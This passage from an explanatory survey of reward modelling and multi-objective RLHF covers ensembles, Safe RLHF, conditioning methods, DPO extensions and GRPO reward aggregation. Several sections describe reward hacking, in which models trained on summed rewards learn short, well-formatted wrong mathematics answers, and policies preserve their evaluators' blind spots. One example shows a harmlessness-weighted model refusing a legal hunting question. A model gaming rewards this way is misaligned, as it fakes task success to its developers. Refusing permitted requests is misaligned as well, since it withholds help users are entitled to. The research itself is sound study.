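Extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. If the improvement is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Doubling the improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold scores well, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the formula may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

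### Whether several reward models help

A common precaution is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. The 2017 study already did this by averaging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Some bad answers still earned high scores from every member. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, pretraining being the long first stage of training on text, than when they differed only in the later training on comparisons.

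Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this with a standard formula. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five models and independent errors, the variance of the average error is 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.6σ², and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5σ². In a test with real models, four judges were equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones.

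Afrin and Shihab also compared five automatic judges with single ones on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges scored them to pick one. On average, using all five judges raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. Choosing by the plain average gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37%. The language model was very weak, so these figures may not apply to stronger ones.

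Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, so an ensemble can be wrong without the disagreement that developers often treat as a warning. If every clip of the delivery robot comes from a forward-facing camera, five reward models may all score a trip as safe even though the robot's rear wheel hit somebody. An ensemble doesn't help with conflicting raters either, because members trained on the even splits between A, B and C would all tend towards equal scores.

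*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models in an ensemble have no shared bias, the gold reward of a policy trained on their average approaches the best attainable value as the ensemble grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. Developers can also lower an answer's score when the models score it differently. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) reports that such methods help in practice, but that developers have little principled guidance on which to use.

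### From tuning weights to learning them

In the Lunar Lander study, tuning weights by hand remained laborious even for practitioners who saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with people's preferences. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also wrote a program that learns the weights from 148 comparisons, and tried it with two training losses. One was the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other, Soft-TAC, is a smooth version of the coefficient:

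L = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in return.

| Source of the weights | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| Practitioners without the coefficient | 20% |
| Practitioners with the coefficient | 63% |
| Learned with the Bradley-Terry loss | 50% |
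| Learned with Soft-TAC | 70% |
| The simulator's own reward | 100% |

Learning with Soft-TAC clearly beat unaided tuning, but its leads over the Bradley-Terry loss and over aided tuning could be due to chance. The simulator's own hand-written reward was better than all of them. In two other simulated tasks, neural networks learned the whole reward from people's ratings, but agents trained on the original rewards again did much better. In Hopper, for example, where a one-legged robot hops forwards, they scored about 2,540, compared with about 1,010 for Soft-TAC and 990 for the Bradley-Terry loss.

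The two losses differed more in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers ranked pairs of laps by time and used each loss to set the weight on progress along the track. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and lap times averaging about 271 seconds, while the Bradley-Terry loss produced a weight of 0.5 and an average of about 278 seconds. For some pairs, no weight could match the ranking. Such pairs strongly affect the Bradley-Terry loss, and here they cancelled out the effect of the other pairs. Comparisons that the model gets badly wrong have little effect on Soft-TAC.

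Ignoring comparisons that disagree with the majority makes sense when they are mistakes, but can be harmful when they express a minority's view. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's reward is about 0.4 higher than B's. The Soft-TAC objective keeps improving as that gap grows, as if every rater had preferred A. If raters are evenly split, its average over them is the same whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has no influence.

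In Lunar Lander and Gran Turismo, the program learned only the weights. People had already decided what to measure, such as distance along the track, and written the formulas. If one of those formulas had been a poor measure of its goal, better weights could have reduced its influence but not corrected it.

### What the accuracy of a learned reward depends on

Comparisons can correct some errors in a written reward. Suppose raters watch street footage of policy D and see the robot drive too close to people. They wouldn't credit it with the nine safety points it gets from the covered sensor. If they saw only the sensor's log, they would make the same mistake as the written reward. Clips of one or two seconds could also mislead them, because such short clips don't show whether a parcel will arrive on time.

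The raters also have to see D. If training discovers it after they have finished, the reward model must estimate how good it is from clips of other policies. The 2017 study reduced this risk by collecting comparisons throughout training, which stopped agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But this requires people to keep comparing clips. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve the evaluator's blind spots.

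RLHF therefore still needs an accurate reward. The designer no longer has to write one, but she has to find suitable raters, show them the right behaviour and check that the fitted reward model predicts their judgements of new behaviour. This approach is useful for goals that people recognise easily but can't put into a formula, such as writing a good poem or making a robot considerate. It is less useful for punctuality, because a clock can measure that more accurately than a rater can.

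Better data and a better model can't resolve a disagreement between raters who want different things. The speed raters and the safety raters rank A, B and C in opposite orders, so no single reward can match both rankings. The company must first decide how much weight to give each group's preferences, and a single learned score doesn't show what the company decided.

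## Learning a separate reward for each objective from feedback

The speed raters and the safety raters disagreed about A, B and C because the designer asked which policy they preferred. She could instead ask separately which policy is more punctual and which is safer. A rater who cares only about on-time delivery can still see that C keeps further from pedestrians than A.

| Question | Speed raters' order | Safety raters' order | Learned order |
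|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | A, B, C | C, B, A | All equal |
| Which is more punctual? | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Which is safer? | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A |

The designer fits one reward model to the answers to each narrow question, and the two models together form the vector reward. The two models rank the options in opposite orders, which shows the conflict that cancelled out in the single reward. The company must still choose a policy, but it can see what it gives up with each one.

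Asking raters about one objective at a time removes disagreements about how much each objective matters, but raters may still disagree about what counts as safe. If some pedestrians find a robot two metres away frightening and others don't, the safety model learns an average that doesn't reflect this disagreement. A rater's view of one objective can also affect their rating of another. For example, a rater annoyed by a late parcel might give the trip a lower safety rating too.

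### Equal weights on unequal scales

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two learned rewards depends only on how consistently raters favour one option, so the rewards have no natural units such as parcels delivered on time. Suppose raters can check punctuality against a clock, and 95% of answers rate A as more punctual than B and 95% rate B as more punctual than C. Safety is harder to judge from a video, so only 73% rate C as safer than B, and 73% rate B as safer than A. The gap between A and B, or between B and C, is then about 3 points of punctuality reward but only about 1 point of safety reward.

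| Policy | Learned speed reward | Learned safety reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With equal weights, policy A scores highest, although nobody said that speed mattered more. If the designer tripled the weight on safety, all three policies would tie at 6. If the raters were unanimous about punctuality, the best-fitting speed gaps would have no upper limit, and their size would depend on when training stopped. Rescaling the rewards before adding them can remove this imbalance, but somebody must still decide how much weight safety should get.

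Ratings on a fixed scale avoid part of the problem. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to predict such ratings. One of their datasets, HelpSteer, contains 37,000 chatbot answers that people scored from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A one-point gap in reward then means a one-point gap on the rating scale, regardless of how many raters agree. But people score single answers less consistently than they compare pairs, and a point of helpfulness may not be worth the same as a point of correctness.

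### A limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) learned separate models of a chatbot's helpfulness and harmfulness. Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, the answer that complied was more helpful but less safe than the one that refused. A single ranking would have forced the workers to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

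The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers, learned from the harmlessness rankings. The safety labels also gave the cost model a fixed zero point, which comparisons alone can't provide. Training pushes the cost of unsafe answers above 0 and the cost of safe ones below 0, as if the workers had also compared each answer with an imaginary one on the borderline between safe and unsafe.

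The chatbot then learns to maximise its average reward, provided that its average cost plus a margin d is at most 0. The algorithm does this by maximising

average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

Training raises λ, the weight on cost, when the chatbot's average cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the average is below it. The developers therefore set a limit on harm instead of tuning λ by hand. If d is 0, the limit doesn't depend on the scale of the cost model, because multiplying every cost by ten doesn't change whether the average is above or below 0.

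A model can keep its average cost within the limit and still give a seriously harmful answer. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average 0, which satisfies the limit when d is 0. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but they settled for limiting the average because the stricter rule is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that their method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies even the average limit.

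Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and human evaluators judged the resulting model more helpful and less harmful than the original. The method also balanced the two goals better than one with fixed weights.

### Comparisons with a single reward

For each pair of answers, Safe RLHF collects two rankings and a safety label for each answer, whereas ordinary RLHF collects one preference. If Safe RLHF produces a better chatbot, the improvement may come partly from the extra labels. Most comparisons between separate rewards and a single reward have the same problem.

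In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) showed that more detailed feedback can help even with only one objective. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from the web without producing toxic text. An automatic detector scored toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward for the whole text, and the other received a reward after every sentence, based on how much that sentence changed the score.

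| Version | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Perplexity roughly measures how unnatural a text is, so lower is better. Both versions used the same detector and had the same goal, so the improvement from 0.130 to 0.081 came from telling the model where the toxicity was, not from a multi-objective method.

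Their second experiment had three objectives. The language model T5-large answered factual questions from supplied passages, and workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unsupported sentences, and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each type of error and added the rewards with fixed weights. The resulting model did better on all three types of error than one trained on the same workers' overall preferences. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question, and workers agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better.

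This is good evidence for asking people specific questions, since the more detailed labels took no more time. It doesn't show how much separate objectives helped on their own, because the model also received some of its rewards phrase by phrase or sentence by sentence. Separate rewards also let the researchers change the weights and train models with different strengths, which a single preference model doesn't allow.

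Marcus Williams (2024) compared separate and single rewards without this difference in timing. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy. Williams trained one preference model per principle and combined their scores into one reward for each answer. The usual method trains a single preference model on an AI's judgements under broad principles. The baselines also included a set of 12 ordinary preference models, because averaging 12 models can help even if they all score answers on the same criteria.

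The separate models outperformed these baselines. When people chatted with two versions of Llama-2-7B, they preferred the multi-objective version by a large margin. A set of GPT-2-medium preference models, one per principle, also predicted people's choices slightly better than a single preference model built on Llama, which has about twenty times as many parameters as each of them. But when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the advantage over a single reward shrank as the trained models grew. The largest had only seven billion parameters, so the benefit may be smaller for current systems.

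Williams tried seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the worst score and Nash welfare, and the differences between their results were indistinguishable from noise. The weighted sum of the 12 learned rewards, which is itself a single reward, did about as well as the non-linear rules. This suggests that the gain came mainly from asking the judge narrower questions.

The separate scores also revealed a flaw in the human data. When Williams fitted the weights to people's choices, only the sycophancy model received a negative weight, because the answers people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. A developer who doesn't want a flattering chatbot can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new feedback. This slightly lowers agreement with the human data, as expected if the data are at fault.

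Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test gives similar evidence, since the reward model trained only on harmlessness did best. But they did not train chatbots on the reward models they compared. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 start from separate rewards and compare ways of using them, so they add little evidence on whether separate rewards work better than a single one.

### Steering one model between trade-offs

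These newer studies examine how a developer can serve users who want different trade-offs. Training a separate language model for every set of weights is the obvious approach, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured how much compute it takes to cover the range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness with LLaMA-2-7B.

| Method | How it serves different trade-offs | GPU hours |
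|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | Trains 11 models | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | Averages one model per objective | 18.53 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Puts target rewards in the prompt | 20.12 |
| Panacea | Builds the weights into the network's layers | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | Puts the weights in the prompt | 8.95 |

Rewarded soups, a method by Ramé and colleagues, starts with one pretrained model and trains a copy of it for each objective. It then averages the copies' parameters, the numbers inside the networks:

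θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful copy and 0.6 in the harmless copy, equal weights give 0.4. This blending produces a new model, whereas the robot's coin toss used either A or C for a whole shift. The user can change the weights without retraining, but the copies must have the same architecture and starting point. Training does not test the blends, so a blend halfway between two good copies may be a poor compromise. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) add in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that making a new blend for every user's request takes a lot of computing resources, especially with many objectives.

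Conditioning avoids the blending by training one model that takes randomly drawn reward weights as an input, an approach also used in other multi-objective problems. For a language model, the weights can go in the prompt, which might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

The model may learn some trade-offs badly if it rarely trains on them. Lee and colleagues found that sampling mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness, where more extreme weights worked better. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. It took about as much GPU time as training one model for a fixed weighting, which was about 9.3 hours for each of the 11 separate models.

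MAESTRO's answers to "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" show the effect of the weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Hunting is legal in many places, so the refusal may show that the harmlessness reward scores refusals too highly. Steering lets a user change the weights on the learned rewards, but it can't correct errors in the rewards themselves.

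Lee and colleagues checked for this kind of dependence by scoring the same answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse than before, apparently because it had fitted the quirks of its original reward models. The new scores still came from reward models, so people might have ranked the methods differently.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put the weights in the prompt, and penalise the model when its average rewards stray too far from the numbers the user asked for. For humour and helpfulness, their model reached a hypervolume of 14.2, compared with 6.8 for separately trained models, 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context and 6.1 for rewarded soups. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it scored 10.2 and the others between 8.9 and 9.3. The separately trained models were at a disadvantage on this measure because they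 covered only five weightings, while the other methods covered 11. These scores also come from reward models, and He and colleagues accept that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

In SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context, the numbers in the prompt are target reward levels rather than weights, and some combinations are impossible. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. There may be no summary that meets both targets, and the model may then behave unpredictably.

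In Wang and colleagues' own method, the user instead specifies a direction, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. An answer rated 4 on both then scores 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8, while one rated 3 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity scores higher, at 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Some answer always scores highest, so the request can always be met. The method repeatedly picks answers by best-of-n sampling and trains the model to imitate them.

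Most of these methods rely on weighted sums, so a user can give harmlessness 80% of the weight but can't ask for the most helpful answer above a minimum level of safety, which is the kind of rule that selects B.

### Training directly on comparisons

Developers can also combine objectives without running reinforcement learning on a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes this possible by using a property of the RLHF objective. For a reward r and a penalty τ on moving away from the starting policy π_ref, the best policy π satisfies

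r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Developers can therefore use the rest of the right-hand side as the reward and fit the policy to people's choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, extended DPO to several objectives. With two, their method first trains an ordinary reward model for one of them, such as safety. It then fits the policy to comparisons of helpfulness, using the probability

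P = σ((Δ − w_s Δ_s) / w_h)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a difference in rewards. Δ is the difference in the policy's implied reward between the two answers, and Δ_s is the difference in the safety model's reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety are w_h and w_s. Subtracting the safety part leaves an estimate of helpfulness alone, which is what the raters judged.

Suppose the first answer is 1 point more helpful and 3 points less safe than the second, and each weight is 0.5. The policy should learn a combined difference of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. The formula then gives (−1 + 1.5) / 0.5 = 1, which matches the difference in helpfulness. The policy therefore learns to favour the second answer even though raters found the first more helpful.

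In theory, this gives the same policy as multi-objective RLHF with the same weights and reward models. Zhou and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed existing methods on safety and question-answering tasks, with a third of the computation of multi-objective RLHF. It still needs a reward model for every objective except one, and a new policy for every set of weights.

Gupta and colleagues combined DPO with conditioning. Their model generates two answers to a prompt that includes the weights, reward models score both answers on each objective, and DPO trains the model to favour the one with the higher weighted score. On PaLM 2 models, this gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups and two other methods that put preferences in the prompt. Soups made from DPO-trained copies scored higher on single objectives but did worse at intermediate weights, because each copy did poorly on the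 objective it hadn't been trained on.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use no reward models in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Their method, RACO, computes a separate DPO loss for each objective. In their summarisation data, people had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the researchers counted the shorter one as more concise. People had chosen the longer summary in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, so the two losses pushed the model towards different summaries in those pairs.

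Adding such losses with weights can improve one objective at the other's expense. RACO adjusts each training step to try to improve both objectives, and limits the adjustment so that an objective with a small weight can't dominate the update. In a safety test judged by GPT-5.1, with a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, RACO won 64% and 79% of comparisons against two rival methods when all three trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With Gemma3-4B-Instruct, it won only 48% and 46%. The judge prioritized harmlessness, and Chen and colleagues explain that RACO had given up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

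### The shortage of suitable data

All these methods need feedback on each objective, and little of it exists. According to Gupta and colleagues, comparisons for different objectives are usually in separate datasets, and collecting good labels for several objectives on the same answers is laborious and probably expensive, even with an AI judge. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues add that datasets are difficult to combine because they define their attributes in incompatible ways. More ambitious systems would need feedback on more objectives. A chatbot designed around Schwartz's theory of basic human values, for example, would have ten.

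PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, fills part of the gap. Its participants rated chatbot answers on several attributes, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. They also stated how important each attribute was to them and gave demographic information. A developer could fit one reward model per attribute and give each participant a personal utility function over the resulting rewards. If one person values creativity and another values factuality, their utility functions would capture that difference, so it wouldn't distort the reward models.

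Vamplew and colleagues call PRISM a major step forward, but its creators acknowledge that it isn't diverse enough. All of its conversations are in English, and its participants were online workers. What people say is important may also differ from what they would choose when attributes conflict.

Some objectives need no human labels. Chen and colleagues, for example, measured conciseness from length. An AI judge can label other objectives cheaply, as in Williams's experiment. But if confident language raises the judge's ratings, it might rate the same false answer highly for both factuality and helpfulness. The two rewards would then share an error, as the members of an ensemble can.

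### Letting raters say "incomparable"

Raters may be able to reveal several objectives without scoring any of them separately. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a rater compare two runs by giving one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The last answer means each run is better in some way and the rater can't choose between them.

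Their model extends Bradley-Terry to several objectives. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first run's lead on each, negative if it is behind. Each answer receives a score:

- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. α and β describe how readily the rater calls runs equal or incomparable, and γ describes how sensitive the rater is to conflict. The table applies the model to the robot's returns, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

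| Pair | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or (3, 3) | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| A or B | 7% | 1% | 4% | 88% |
| A or C | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

Fitting this model is harder than fitting an ordinary reward model because its loss isn't convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. For the answer "incomparable", the loss is −log P, where P is the probability of that answer. If the first run leads by 5 on speed and trails by 5 on safety, P is 90% and the loss is about 0.1. The same is true if the leads are reversed. Halfway between these cases, the runs are equal, P falls to 22% and the loss rises to about 1.5. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

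Drago and colleagues prove that no other formula would avoid this problem. Their proof assumes only that the most likely answer is a clear preference when one run is far better on everything, "equally good" when the runs are equal, and "incomparable" when each run is far ahead on some objective. No model that meets these conditions has a convex loss for all four answers, so training may stop at a local optimum. The bound on the resulting error includes a term that depends on how often raters answer "incomparable" and doesn't shrink with more data. Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the global optimum for two objectives, but finding it for three remains an open problem.

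Even a perfect fit recovers only part of the rewards. If the utilities are weighted sums of known features, enough varied comparisons determine the sum of each run's utilities. With two objectives, they also determine the individual rewards, except for which reward belongs to which objective and how strongly the two conflict. For example, a run worth (10, 0) is indistinguishable from one worth (7.5, 2.5) if the rater in the second case is twice as sensitive to conflict.

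If the conflict between the learned rewards is only half its true size, trying every weight from 0 to 1 on them covers only true weights from 0.25 to 0.75. Each resulting policy is best for some weighting of the true rewards, but the designer may miss policies suited to weights near 0 or 1.

Objectives are much harder to separate when there are three. The model uses only the sum and spread of the first run's leads over the other run, so it predicts the same answers for leads of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1), which have the same sum and standard deviation. But the first run is worse on the third objective when the leads are (2, 2, −1), and is not worse on any objective when they are (3, 0, 0). Policies that do best on the sum remain correct, but others may be only approximately Pareto-optimal. With more than three objectives, the guarantees for these other policies become too weak to be useful.

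These results are mathematical, illustrated with a small grid world, so it is unclear how reliably people would use the fourth answer, "incomparable". A rater might choose it because a clip is confusing. It also would not have helped with the original disagreement over A, B and C, because each speed rater and each safety rater had a clear favourite and no reason to choose it.

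## Combining several rewards when training language models

Training can go wrong when a developer combines several rewards, even if each one is accurate. Mathematics problems are a good test of this because a program can check the final answer, length and format exactly. Two studies from 2026 found that language models trained on the sum of such rewards can neglect the mathematics and optimize for the easier rewards instead.

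### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Each answer is compared with the group, so the developer doesn't need a second network to predict the expected reward.

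The usual way to combine several rewards is to add them up for each answer and then normalise the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. An answer that beats the other on both rewards therefore influences training no more than one that beats it on only one.

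Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and adds the results. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. The table shows the advantages before this rescaling.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
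| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GDPO doesn't preserve every difference. If the delivery robot earns rewards of (1, 0) on one trip and (0, 1) on another, each trip scores 0.71 on one reward and −0.71 on the other, for a total of 0. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with three answers, where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. They say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, but the separate scores are opposites and cancel when added. With equal weights, this is the right result, because the developer has declared the two kinds of answer equally good.

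### How much separate normalisation helps

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model must choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they instead trained a model using GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, it never produced the correct format.

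They then trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. On AIME, a difficult competition, the smallest model was right 23.1% of the time after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Before training it had been right 29.8% of the time, but 91.5% of its answers had exceeded the limit. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. Two larger models also scored two to three percentage points higher on AIME with GDPO than with GRPO, but training with exact rewards for correctness and length had made both less accurate than before, although their answers were much shorter.

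Other researchers have found less consistent benefits from GDPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO scored 33.8% on tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.6% for GRPO, but 35.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 36.3% for GRPO. On programming problems, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two were about level for models with up to 3 billion parameters, and that GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. Separate normalisation is a reasonable default, but its advantage over GRPO is usually small.

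### When format and length crowd out accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. They gave equal weight to three rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

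The model had learned to write short, tidy, wrong answers. Each of these scores 2, while a correct answer that is long and untidy scores 1. A correct answer that is also short and tidy scores 3, so the total still ranks the best kind of answer first. Format and length were easier to learn than correctness, so the model did not learn to write such answers. Once most of the eight answers in a group are short and wrong, GRPO has few examples in which a correct answer earns a higher reward. If all eight score 2, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

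The problem came from adding the rewards together. Each one measured its own goal correctly, unlike in ordinary reward hacking, where the reward itself is faulty.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. Each of the K rewards gets a priority U, the product of three numbers. One is larger when the reward's average lags behind the others, another when the reward varies a lot, and the third when it has stopped improving. The weights are proportional to the priorities and average 1:

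wᵢ = K × Uᵢ / (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_K)

Suppose the accuracy reward averages 0.1, the format and length rewards average 0.95 each, and the rewards differ only in how far they fall short. With the default settings, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.6 and the other two get about 0.2 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then gets a total reward of about 0.4, while a long, badly formatted correct answer gets about 2.6.

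The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks. "Accuracy favoured" means that accuracy had twice the weight of each other reward throughout.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, accuracy favoured | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
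| GDPO, AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

AMRP raised accuracy by 23 points over equal weights, but format compliance fell by 24 points. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long answers, which may hit the length limit before the model closes its formatting tags. The plain average of the three scores is 75.4 for equal weights and 66.8 for AMRP, so AMRP did worse if the three scores matter equally. It did better only for people who care most about accuracy. Most people who want a mathematics model do, so equal weights were the wrong utility function for them.

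Giving accuracy a larger fixed weight recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and changing the algorithm recovered more. With equal weights, accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards. Much of the loss therefore came from combining equal weights with GRPO.

AMRP helped more when the rewards conflicted more strongly. On questions that required citations, it raised the average of correctness and citation quality from 51.0 to 59.1 for one model and from 59.2 to 75.6 for another. On general chatbot answers, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rise together, it gained less than one point.

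### A proof that the easier reward can win

Yuan and colleagues' model might have recovered with more training. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that the easier reward can also win in the long run. They consider a single prompt with a primary reward, such as correctness, and a secondary one, such as brevity. Each reward is 0 or 1, and the language model has three strategies:

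- The useless strategy earns neither reward.
- The easy strategy always earns the secondary reward, and earns the primary one as well with probability η.
- The hard strategy earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

The proof assumes that η and ρ are below 1. It covers any rule that treats the rewards alike, never lowers the combined reward when one of them rises, and gives a higher combined reward for earning one than for earning none. It uses GRPO's average update, ignoring the randomness of individual groups. Under these assumptions, the probability of the easy strategy approaches 1, even if the hard strategy was much more likely at the start.

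The reason is clearest for a plain sum. If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the two strategies earn on average:

- easy: 1 + 0.1 = 1.1
- hard: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.01

The hard strategy gives the right answer 91% of the time and the easy one only 10%. The summed reward still favours the easy strategy, because that strategy always earns some reward.

The success rates in this model are fixed, but a real language model can get better at mathematics or learn to write answers that are both short and correct, so the theorem doesn't predict the outcome of every training run. It also doesn't show that a sum is wrong for every developer, since one who values brevity as much as correctness would want the easy strategy. But for a developer who values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the hard strategy is worth 0.83 and the easy one 0.19.

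She could train with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. An ordinary policy-gradient method would then favor the hard strategy whenever ρ is above about 0.11, but GRPO can cancel the weights. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem, all incorrect and only one short. The short answer gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0, so its advantage is about 2.65. The advantage would be the same with a brevity weight of 0.001, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks with the weight.

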